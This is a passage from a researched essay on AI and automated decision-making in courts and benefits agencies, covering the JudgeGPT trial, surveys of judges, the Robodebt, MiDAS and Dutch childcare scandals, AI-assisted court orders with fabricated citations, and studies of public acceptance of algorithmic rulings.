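However, a fifth of prompts can amount to a much smaller share of rulings. A judge who sent 200 prompts would have handed over substantive questions in about 40 of them. Even if each concerned a different case, that would be about 4% of the cases he decided. Heavy users will have done it more often, and the logs don't show whether a judge copied the answer, rewrote it or threw it away.

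The logs also don't cover judges' use of other chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges without JudgeGPT called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to JudgeGPT rather than of AI in general, and may understate how much LLMs affect judging.

The course seems to have changed how judges divided the work with the tool, as well as how much they used it. Judges who took it asked for more summaries and text improvements and fewer answers to open legal questions, and they appear to have been more willing to decide before asking the assistant to put the decision into words. This is one of the few results a court can act on. If an institution hands out an LLM without teaching people to use it, they may use it less, and a larger share of that use may be risky.

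### What American federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 American federal judges whether they used AI. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool at work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30 per cent.

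Only two of the judges who replied (1.8 per cent) said they used AI to make decisions. The same number used it to draft documents they file in cases, and 4.5 per cent used it to inform decisions. These figures suggest that few federal judges knowingly hand over their rulings, but they may not be reliable. Nearly four in five judges didn't reply, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI or unusually comfortable talking about it. A judge who lets a chatbot decide also has a reason not to mention it. Some answers were inconsistent too, as fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work had named a tool they used, at least rarely, a few questions earlier.

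Judges may also not know how AI is used in their own chambers. They reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and some admitted that they weren't sure. About a quarter had no official policy. One described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist, which the clerk could tell because he had already done the research. If another clerk submits the AI's memo as his own, the judge may still decide independently, but on the basis of research that no person has done. This seems to have happened with the orders that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew.

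### Why a draft is different from a score

A risk score gives the judge a number or a label on one narrow question. The judge still has to choose the outcome and give reasons, and disagreeing with the score takes no more effort than agreeing. An LLM's draft supplies the outcome, the reasons and a selection of the facts, so a judge who disagrees has to write something else. Under time pressure, that extra work alone could lead judges to keep a draft they would never have written, even if they trust the machine no more than Dane County's judge trusted the score.

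A draft can also influence a ruling without changing who wins. Suppose the official handling Lind's claim receives a draft refusal and decides to pay her instead. He might change the last paragraph but keep the sentence saying that advice from unofficial sources rarely counts. An agreement rate would count this as overruling the machine, yet the machine's reading of "good cause" would stay in a decision issued under his name, where colleagues may consult it later.

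Omissions are harder to see in an AI draft than in a risk score, whose nine factors are public and the same for everyone. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 whether an American agency had properly answered objections to a change in its environmental rules. In 18 minutes it searched a file of 88,800 public comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with citations that a reader could check. They found the memo a useful starting point. But when they inspected the steps, they saw that Claude had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it could have missed an objection that only one group raised. Nothing in the memo showed this limit.

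Written reasons can also help a reviewer catch the machine's mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, built an LLM assistant that checks debt claims the debtor hasn't answered and quotes the document behind each recommendation. They tested it on 66 law students. Those with the assistant were about a quarter faster and, on average across the legal requirements, 4.9 percentage points more accurate. On the hardest requirement, the date of the last payment, students alone were right 78 per cent of the time, the assistant alone 86 per cent, and students using the assistant 88 per cent, which they could not have reached just by copying it. The study lasted four hours, though, and Worledge and colleagues warn that over months people might come to rely on the tool too much or too little.

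Their work also shows that review without AI can be a formality. They examined 100 requests for judgment at a California court and found serious defects in six. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements they checked, and its staff had perhaps four minutes for each case. Such a court would lose little independent judgment by adopting an AI assistant and might gain some.

Scores are also easier to study than drafts because researchers can partly check a bail decision against what the defendant did next, while no later event shows whether a judge read "good cause" correctly. Mehmood and colleagues therefore had to rely on appeals and on a model's assessment of the writing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that even for scores, the evidence comes from the decision system that researchers want to improve.

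The modest effects in Dane County and Utah are poor evidence about drafts, which could sway judges more than a number does, because rewriting takes effort, or less, because bad reasons are easier to spot than a bad number. The JudgeGPT trial doesn't settle this either, since it randomised access to a chatbot, not the drafts judges received in particular cases. A direct test would give officials the same invented file on a claim like Lind's, with a draft award, a draft refusal or no draft. If officials given the draft refusal rejected the claim far more often than those given the draft award, the draft would be strongly influencing the decision.

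## How wrong rulings were found and who answered for them

An experiment with draft refusals could show how often officials accept a wrong one, but not how long the mistake would last after the letter was sent or who would have to correct it. Governments and courts have learned this from real cases. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, officials used software to help demand money from many people who owed little or nothing. In the United States, two federal judges issued orders containing made-up quotations.

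### Averaging a year's wages

Australians who are studying or out of work can claim a benefit that shrinks as their earnings rise. The law bases the payment on what they actually earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people declared with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. Where the gap was largest, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the gap, asked the employer for exact pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

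Robodebt, as Australians came to call the scheme that replaced most of these reviews, began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official overview of the scheme. The department asked people to go online and explain the gap. If they didn't reply, or if they agreed with their employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the department claimed an overpayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

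Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. From January to June she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit. Her employer tells the tax office only her total earnings for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

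| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | she didn't claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

The department would demand A$5,850 (13 times A$450), or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates, the program would have put all the money in the first half of the year and found no debt. She might have confirmed the A$26,000 online, since it was correct for the year, without knowing how the department would use it.

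Disproving the debt was hard. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the reviews went back about five years. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most recipients.

### Who chose averaging

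Officials at the Department of Human Services devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services asked its lawyers about the idea in late 2014, and they advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need a change in the law, and he approved further work on it. Less than two weeks later, the proposal for cabinet stated that no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March.

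Robodebt supports the view that authority passes to the builders, but only if the builders include the senior officials who commissioned the program. The programmers coded those officials' instructions, which were unlawful. Calling averaging an interpretation of the statute is also a stretch, because nobody had argued that "actual income" could mean an equal share of the yearly total. Officials replaced parliament's rule with one that was cheaper to apply, and cabinet approved the program without being told about the change.

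### Tribunal rulings in private

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on averaging were unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year, and his appointment ended in September. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal rejected a debt because it was based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The Commission noted that in those 114 cases the tribunal had not considered the relevant law as Carney had.

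The department never appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. First-tier hearings and decisions were private, so the department could cancel one person's debt and go on sending the same letter to others. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of the department's internal reviews, told the Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

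About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The tribunal made 545 decisions on averaging, roughly one for every thousand of those people. Formally, the tribunal had the power to interpret the statute, not the department. But the department treated each ruling as settling only one person's debt, and until 2019 it applied its own reading to everyone who did not appeal.

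Other checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, also warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

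Carney published his argument in 2018, after leaving the tribunal. His article and another ruling prompted Social Services to consult a law firm, which said in draft advice in August 2018 that averaging was not permitted. The department left the draft unfinished. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law, and the government then stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. By then almost five years had passed since the first legal warning and two and a half since Carney's first ruling.

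### Compensation without prosecution

The scheme took more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One of them, Felicity de Somerville, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She could no longer afford medical care for her sick daughter.

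The government refunded or cancelled the debts and settled a class action, which paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024 because further evidence had convinced them it was unfair. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) puts the government's bill for the second settlement at A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Payments of fixed sums were to start in October, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers put the total won or refunded at more than A$2.4 billion, Information Age reports. Officials had predicted the reviews would bring in A$1.1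 billion.

Taxpayers paid all of that. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was too weak and the key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal court.

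Robodebt eventually had a forum in Bovens's sense, but the powers investigators used to get explanations also made those explanations unusable in a criminal trial. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to tell people when a computer makes a decision, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance rulings that involve significant points of law. The last recommendation bears most directly on who interprets a statute, because an agency finds it harder to ignore a ruling that other claimants can cite.

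### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government billions of dollars after the 2008 recession (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud, including in claims up to six years old.

Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two sets of records cannot prove. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When records didn't match, the system sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. If nobody answered within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud, so the agency and its contractors were in effect treating silence as proof of intent. Many who didn't answer had found work and no longer checked their accounts. The penalty was four times the disputed amount.

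Reported error rates differ because they measure different things. The state auditor found in early 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would exaggerate the problem. But the agency then reviewed cases whether or not anyone had appealed, and its first results showed a 93 per cent error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that this rate applied to findings that no person had checked.

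The automatic findings stopped in August 2015, after 23 months. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had given people such poor notice that they could not appeal in time. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, exposed the system's flaws, and in 2019 a new governor put him in charge of the agency, Bridge Michigan reports. The state had moved the director who ran the agency during the scandal to special projects, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017).

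The agency finished its full review of 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in August 2017. It promised to refund $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The refunds did not compensate people for the harm caused by losing the money. Claimants had sued for damages in 2015, and the state fought them until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2022. That October the attorney general agreed to pay $20 million.

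Most of the people the system accused got nothing from the settlement. It covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit (Michigan Public, 2022). About 8,100 of some 40,000 accused people appeared to qualify, according to the AI Incident Database, for an average of roughly $2,500 each before lawyers' fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automatic findings. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) notes that the state had by then acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

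### The Dutch "all or nothing" rule

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials and judges made the most damaging error. An algorithm helped choose the victims, and accounts often present the scandal as its work.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. For some of that time the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Staff also identified many of the families without the model, by investigating childcare agencies they suspected of fraud.

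Officials' reading of the statute caused the ruin. They held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share of the cost had no right to any allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €8,000 and a mother has receipts for only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. On the "all or nothing" reading, she must repay the full €8,000. On a proportionate reading, she has shown costs of €9,500, so she keeps 80 per cent of that (€7,600) and repays €400.

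For most of the 2010s, the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, upheld the harsh reading of the law, under which families had to repay the full allowance. In October 2019 it held instead that the law allowed the tax authority to demand a proportionate sum, although Parliament had not changed the provisions. An unbiased risk model would have spread the harm more fairly, but the families it picked would still have received demands for the full allowance.

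Several people saw the problem earlier. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began representing parents from one childcare agency in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of those families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't act on the memo. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions until a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The report blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts.

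The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it eventually recognised tens of thousands.

The Dutch case is a problem for the view that a human author is enough to protect people. Named officials signed the demands, and judges heard the parents and gave reasons. The case doesn't help the fourth view much either. A model trained on Dutch case law up to 2018 would have learned the "all or nothing" rule, and an examiner who checked its answers against the Council of State's rulings would have marked them all correct.

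### Invented plaintiffs in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited statements from four people who, as the appeal court later put it, "may not even exist". It also quoted the statute as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", but neither phrase appears in it. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes these errors.

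The state's lawyers pointed out the mistakes in the order on 22 July, and the court replaced it the next day. The court backdated the new version, removed the old one from public view and refused to restore it, calling the mistakes clerical.

Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. An early draft went out without the usual checks, which he blamed on "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print out each cited case. He maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning, which is hard to accept because the order misquoted the law it was blocking.

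Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, vacated it and gave the case to another judge. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the court describing the orders as "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Another reason for its decision was that the panel thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Even the corrected July order had cited a case that does not exist. A local news site questioned that citation within days, but it stayed in the record for 15 months.

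The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction, although lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar. Much of the harm fell on the people who had won the injunction. The state can enforce the law again while the case proceeds, so teachers and students have lost their protection because of errors they did not make. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused on 30 June 2025 to dismiss a lawsuit by CorMedix shareholders. On 22 July, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to him about fake quotations and misstated outcomes of earlier cases, and he withdrew the opinion the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. His corrected opinion in late August reached the same result. Neals (2025) told Grassley, who had also written to him, that a law school intern had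 used ChatGPT for research without permission and against chambers policy. He has since put that policy in writing.

Both judges said this voluntarily in reply to a senator's letter, and nobody could have forced them to. Judicial immunity would almost certainly have blocked a lawsuit, as it did in Nevada. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* quotes the law professor Christina Frohock, who doubted that the public would ever learn what had happened.

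### Noticing an error and stopping it

Lawyers for the losing side found most of the Mississippi errors in two days and the New Jersey ones in three weeks. People who got letters from a benefits agency took years to get the errors in them corrected. Part of the explanation is that a litigant's lawyer knows the case. Mississippi's lawyers knew who was suing the state, so 11 extra plaintiffs were easy to spot. A wrong reading of a benefits rule looks like an ordinary calculation, so someone who earned A$26,000 last year may well assume the department got it right.

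A litigant can also write to the judge who made the mistake, and the judge can withdraw the order the same week. An Australian with a debt notice, by contrast, had to persuade an agency that was relying on the money. Judges have little reason to keep an order full of invented names, especially once the other side has pointed them out. Yet Wingate was reluctant to leave his original order on the public record, which suggests that an institution with a billion dollars at stake might be even more reluctant to expose its mistakes.

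But the benefits agencies had been warned. Government lawyers had objected to averaging before Robodebt began, and the Dutch tax authority had Palmen's memo two and a half years before the Council of State changed its reading. Most of the delay came after somebody had noticed the problem. It ended when the objections reached outsiders willing to press them, such as a court, an auditor, a newspaper or a parliamentary committee.

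In all three benefit scandals, the most useful critics had seen many cases. Carney heard one appeal after another, González Pérez represented families with the same problem, and Gray worked with claimants whom MiDAS had accused. A person with a single letter can't tell whether the mistake is in her file or in the system. An agency could find out by counting its reversals. If it loses 92 per cent of the appeals against its fraud findings, it should stop issuing such findings until it knows why. Counting reversals will still miss errors that people don't appeal, so JudgeGPT's steady appeal rate gives Pakistan's courts only limited reassurance.

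### Did people do better at the same scale?

Robodebt's planners expected 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. At 20,000 a year, the old teams would have needed about 43 years, so the realistic alternative to the program was to leave most of the files unreviewed. That would probably have been better even for the budget, because officers already checked the files with the largest gaps each year, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money people owed.

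The old reviews were more accurate because an officer asked the person and the employer for the facts. In 2015 the department also ran a version of the new scheme by hand, in which staff took the employers' totals as proof of a debt if nobody replied. They were applying the same unlawful rule, and the debts were no more real when a person applied it. Dutch officials could likewise demand an entire allowance back without software.

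Michigan allows a more direct comparison. The engineer Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, split the 62,784 cases in the agency's full review into two groups. The computer alone decided 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were still wrong. Staff may have received different sorts of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what they contributed, but it suggests that they removed about half of the errors.

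More human checking can also leave unemployed people waiting for money they need for rent. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency closed 99.9 per cent of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review. By December 2022 it had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Staff also need the power to correct the errors they find, which Colorado's caseworkers lacked.

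The times in the table run from the start of the practice or the date of the order, unless it gives another starting point.

| Case | Reading of the rule | Who chose it | Who exposed it | Time to correction | Who paid | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in a fortnight is an equal share of the total | Senior officials, with a minister's approval | Government lawyers, tribunal members, academics | Nearly five years from the first legal warning | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | Two officials found corrupt, no prosecution |
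| MiDAS | A mismatch and no reply mean fraud | The agency and its contractors | Claimants' advocates, state auditor | 23 months to stop, nearly four years to review the cases | Claimants, then the state | Agency director reassigned |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Any unproved share of the cost cancels the whole allowance | Tax officials, upheld by the highest administrative court | Parents' lawyer, ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | Most of the 2010s | Parents, then taxpayers | Government resigned, no criminal investigation of the tax authority |
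| Wingate's orders | The statute bans phrases it does not contain | Nobody deliberately; the words came from an AI-assisted draft | The state's lawyers, a news site, the appeal court | Three days for the first order, 15 months for the invented case | Mainly the plaintiffs, who lost their injunction | Judge lost the case, no sanction |
| Neals's opinion | Earlier cases had outcomes and wording they did not have | Nobody deliberately; an intern used ChatGPT | The company's lawyer | 23 days | The parties, in time and legal fees | Judge took action over the intern |

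## Do people accept rulings made with AI?

Most Australians who received a Robodebt letter never challenged it at a tribunal. Some presumably thought the department was right, and others couldn't face the argument. Not challenging a debt is weak evidence of accepting it, so researchers ask people directly, usually whether a procedure was fair or a decision was legitimate. Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* borrows its definition of legitimacy from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people find an authority legitimate when they feel obliged to obey it whatever they gain or lose. Tyler's research suggests that this feeling depends heavily on fair procedures and a chance to be heard.

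Public acceptance is legitimacy in Weber's sense, which is different from a right to rule. If a program misread the statute on late claims, its refusals would be unlawful even if nine in ten people in Marta Lind's country accepted them. A court that loses public approval by protecting an unpopular minority can also keep its authority. But people who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey it, and their reasons may point to something they are entitled to in a ruling.

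### Losing to a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a short story in which a man received an unfavorable ruling. In one version, an arbitrator refused him a refund on a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In another, a court kept him in jail before his trial because the police had found marijuana in his car. In a third, he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a frightened teller died of a heart attack when he robbed a bank.

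The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John could put his case in person, and whether people could follow the decision. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the versions people could follow, the decision came from a flowchart that anyone could retrace. In the others, it was too complex to describe simply. Each participant read one story and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

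Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and a decision that people could understand raised them by 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, who rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised ratings by about 0.29 points.

Together, a hearing and a clear decision raised the algorithm's rating by about as much as the gap between it and a human judge, so an algorithm that offered both scored roughly the same as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. But the comparison is uneven, because hearings and clear decisions helped human judges at least as much, as the average ratings in the bail study show.

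| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Decision too complex to follow | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Decision that people could follow | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

The slightly larger gaps in the second and fourth rows may be due to chance. A court that gave everyone a hearing would seem fairer to more people, but they would still see human judges as fairer than AI. Lind's agency holds no hearings on late claims, so it might gain approval by replacing an official who only reads her file with a program that asks her what happened.

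The kind of case mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first study, a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund received an average rating of about 3.6, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence received about 4.4. Chen and colleagues wonder whether people distrust private arbitration, but they did not design the study to test that.

The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and the chance to speak for only 2 per cent. If these estimates are right, algorithms could close much of the gap by performing better and becoming known for it, which would please defenders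 of the fourth view. But the estimates assume that, apart from trust in legal authorities, which the researchers adjusted for, nothing influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge might have rated it lower on both accuracy and fairness.

### Appeals and arbitrary reasons

For *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys in which they varied the importance of a company's decision, its safeguards, its outcome and the information the algorithm used. Decisions seemed more legitimate when the outcome was good, or when people had the right to appeal a bad one. Notifying people about the algorithm or publishing a statement of its likely impact generally did not help. Most of the gains disappeared when the algorithm relied on race or the day of the week. Martin and Waldman stress that they were measuring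 how legitimate such decisions seem to people, not defending them.

Respondents could object to the day of the week only because they read about it in the survey. If the program at Lind's agency marked down claims from her postcode, she would see only a polite letter and an appeal form, and she would probably think better of the procedure than it deserved.

### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

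*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar, built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached since 2019. Over six weeks, the researchers surveyed 398 people as they left either Mindar's hall or a neighbouring building where a human priest preached. They paid each person 1,000 yen, about $8, and invited them to give any part of it to the temple.

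Of the visitors who heard Mindar, the robot preacher, 68 per cent donated, compared with 80 per cent of those who heard the priest. Visitors also rated each preacher's credibility on a five-point scale, judging whether the preacher was a good role model, treated others well because of religion and believed the sermon. The priest scored 3.5 and the robot 3.1. The researchers did not assign visitors to the two buildings at random, and those who heard Mindar were less likely to believe in God (39 per cent against 62). The difference in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for belief in God, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

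Jackson and colleagues ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some days and a human on others, chosen at random. Both delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, Taoism's central text. The 239 visitors in the study each received five Singapore dollars. Those who came on the robot's days gave the temple roughly a quarter less and were less willing to hand out its flyers. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot 1.15 points below the human preacher and the temple itself 0.8 points lower. A court considering an AI judge might worry that the temple lost credibility along with the robot. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so it compared only a few robot days with a few human days.

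Jackson and colleagues explain the results with a theory about how religions spread. According to the theory, people learn from teachers who make sacrifices that they wouldn't make unless they believed what they taught, such as a monk's celibacy, and a robot makes no such sacrifices. In a third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online, and the researchers told some of them that an AI had written it. Those readers rated the author's credibility at 4.4 out of 10, against 7.6 for a human author, and its capacity to think and feel at 3.3, against 8.6. The researchers' statistical model suggests that readers found the AI less credible because they thought it had less of a mind.

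They also asked those readers whether the AI or the person who trained it was more responsible for the sermon. The answers averaged 5.8 on a ten-point scale, close to the midpoint, so as a group the readers held neither more responsible.

Mindar gave sermons and wasn't asked for rulings, such as whether a marriage was over. Still, the explanation supports the view behind Egypt's fatwa against relying on AI for fatwas, that religious guidance needs a person who can be held responsible for it. It also suggests a difference between courts and temples. Chen and colleagues' participants mostly doubted the algorithm's accuracy, which better technology could change. But Jackson and colleagues suspect that robots won't be fully credible as religious figures as long as people think robots have less of a mind than humans.

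### The same answer for everyone

Zhang and Xu (2025) argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that an AI that gives the same answer in every similar case can put people off for that very reason. They expect people to welcome this consistency in tasks with clear, checkable answers, such as reviewing contracts, and to resist it where a ruling depends on values. GPT-4o showed this consistency in Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, where it followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, which discusses the European right to a fair trial, similarly warns that AI may be more consistent than judges and still damage people's sense of procedural justice.

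Suppose ten people claim late because library volunteers misled them. Officials accept four of the claims and refuse six, depending on who opens the file, whereas a model refuses all ten. The outcome no longer depends on luck, but Lind, one of the ten, receives only her own letter and can't see that the other nine are the same. She notices that nobody took an interest in her mother's stroke. She has also lost a four-in-ten chance of finding an official who would be persuaded.

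There is little evidence that this happens. Zhang and Xu gather survey results from 2023 to 2025. In one survey, 79 per cent of lawyers used LLM tools, and in another, 96 per cent of respondents thought it would go too far for AI to represent clients in court. They also report that 70 per cent of the public supported LLMs in a supporting role, while only 2 per cent highly trusted them with key decisions. These figures come from different people answering different questions, and they don't separate a dislike of uniformity from other objections to a machine. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't happen. The gap between human and algorithm was not significantly larger for choosing a manslaughter sentence, which involves weighing blame, than for deciding whether a lens is smudged, which does not.

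Abiri gives a different reason why good performance may not win acceptance. Social media companies gave people many more ways to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few firms should decide what everyone sees. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions and publishes reasons. In Abiri's view, such a board can help justify how the company applies its rules, but not its power to decide what people see. Chen and colleagues' participants had little reason to raise this objection, because the story presented the algorithm as the established way of deciding such cases. A government that replaced its benefits officials with a model would have to answer that objection.

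### Invented cases and new habits

Participants who read about John Smith had nothing at stake. A person who had just been jailed might care far more about being heard than the 2 per cent figure suggests, while someone who had waited eight months for a benefit might care mostly about speed. The temple visitors were worshippers giving away real money, and they also preferred the human, so the preference isn't just a product of invented stories. But Chen and colleagues did not question people leaving a courtroom, so their findings are a poor guide to how a losing party feels.

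Opinion may also change as people get used to AI. The first John Smith study dates from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and described an algorithm that used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". A computer that could conduct a hearing was hard to imagine then, but an LLM can now question a claimant and write her a page of reasons. Giving reasons seems to make public decisions look fairer, which is the subject of a 2026 paper by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam. The National Center for State Courts (2023), which supports American state courts, speculated that people used to search engines might accept AI doing a judge's initial research.

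There is little sign that people have come to accept AI as the judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found that participants still rated machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. Professionals have changed their habits more than their views on who should decide. Surveys cited by Zhang and Xu show that the share of American lawyers using AI rose from 19 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent, but only 9 per cent of American judges thought courts should use LLMs. These figures are rough, since Zhang and Xu put the share of undecided judges at 68 per cent in one place and 58 per cent in another. A small shift in opinion since 2022 would be easy to miss without a survey that asks similar people the same question every year.

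### A brief human check

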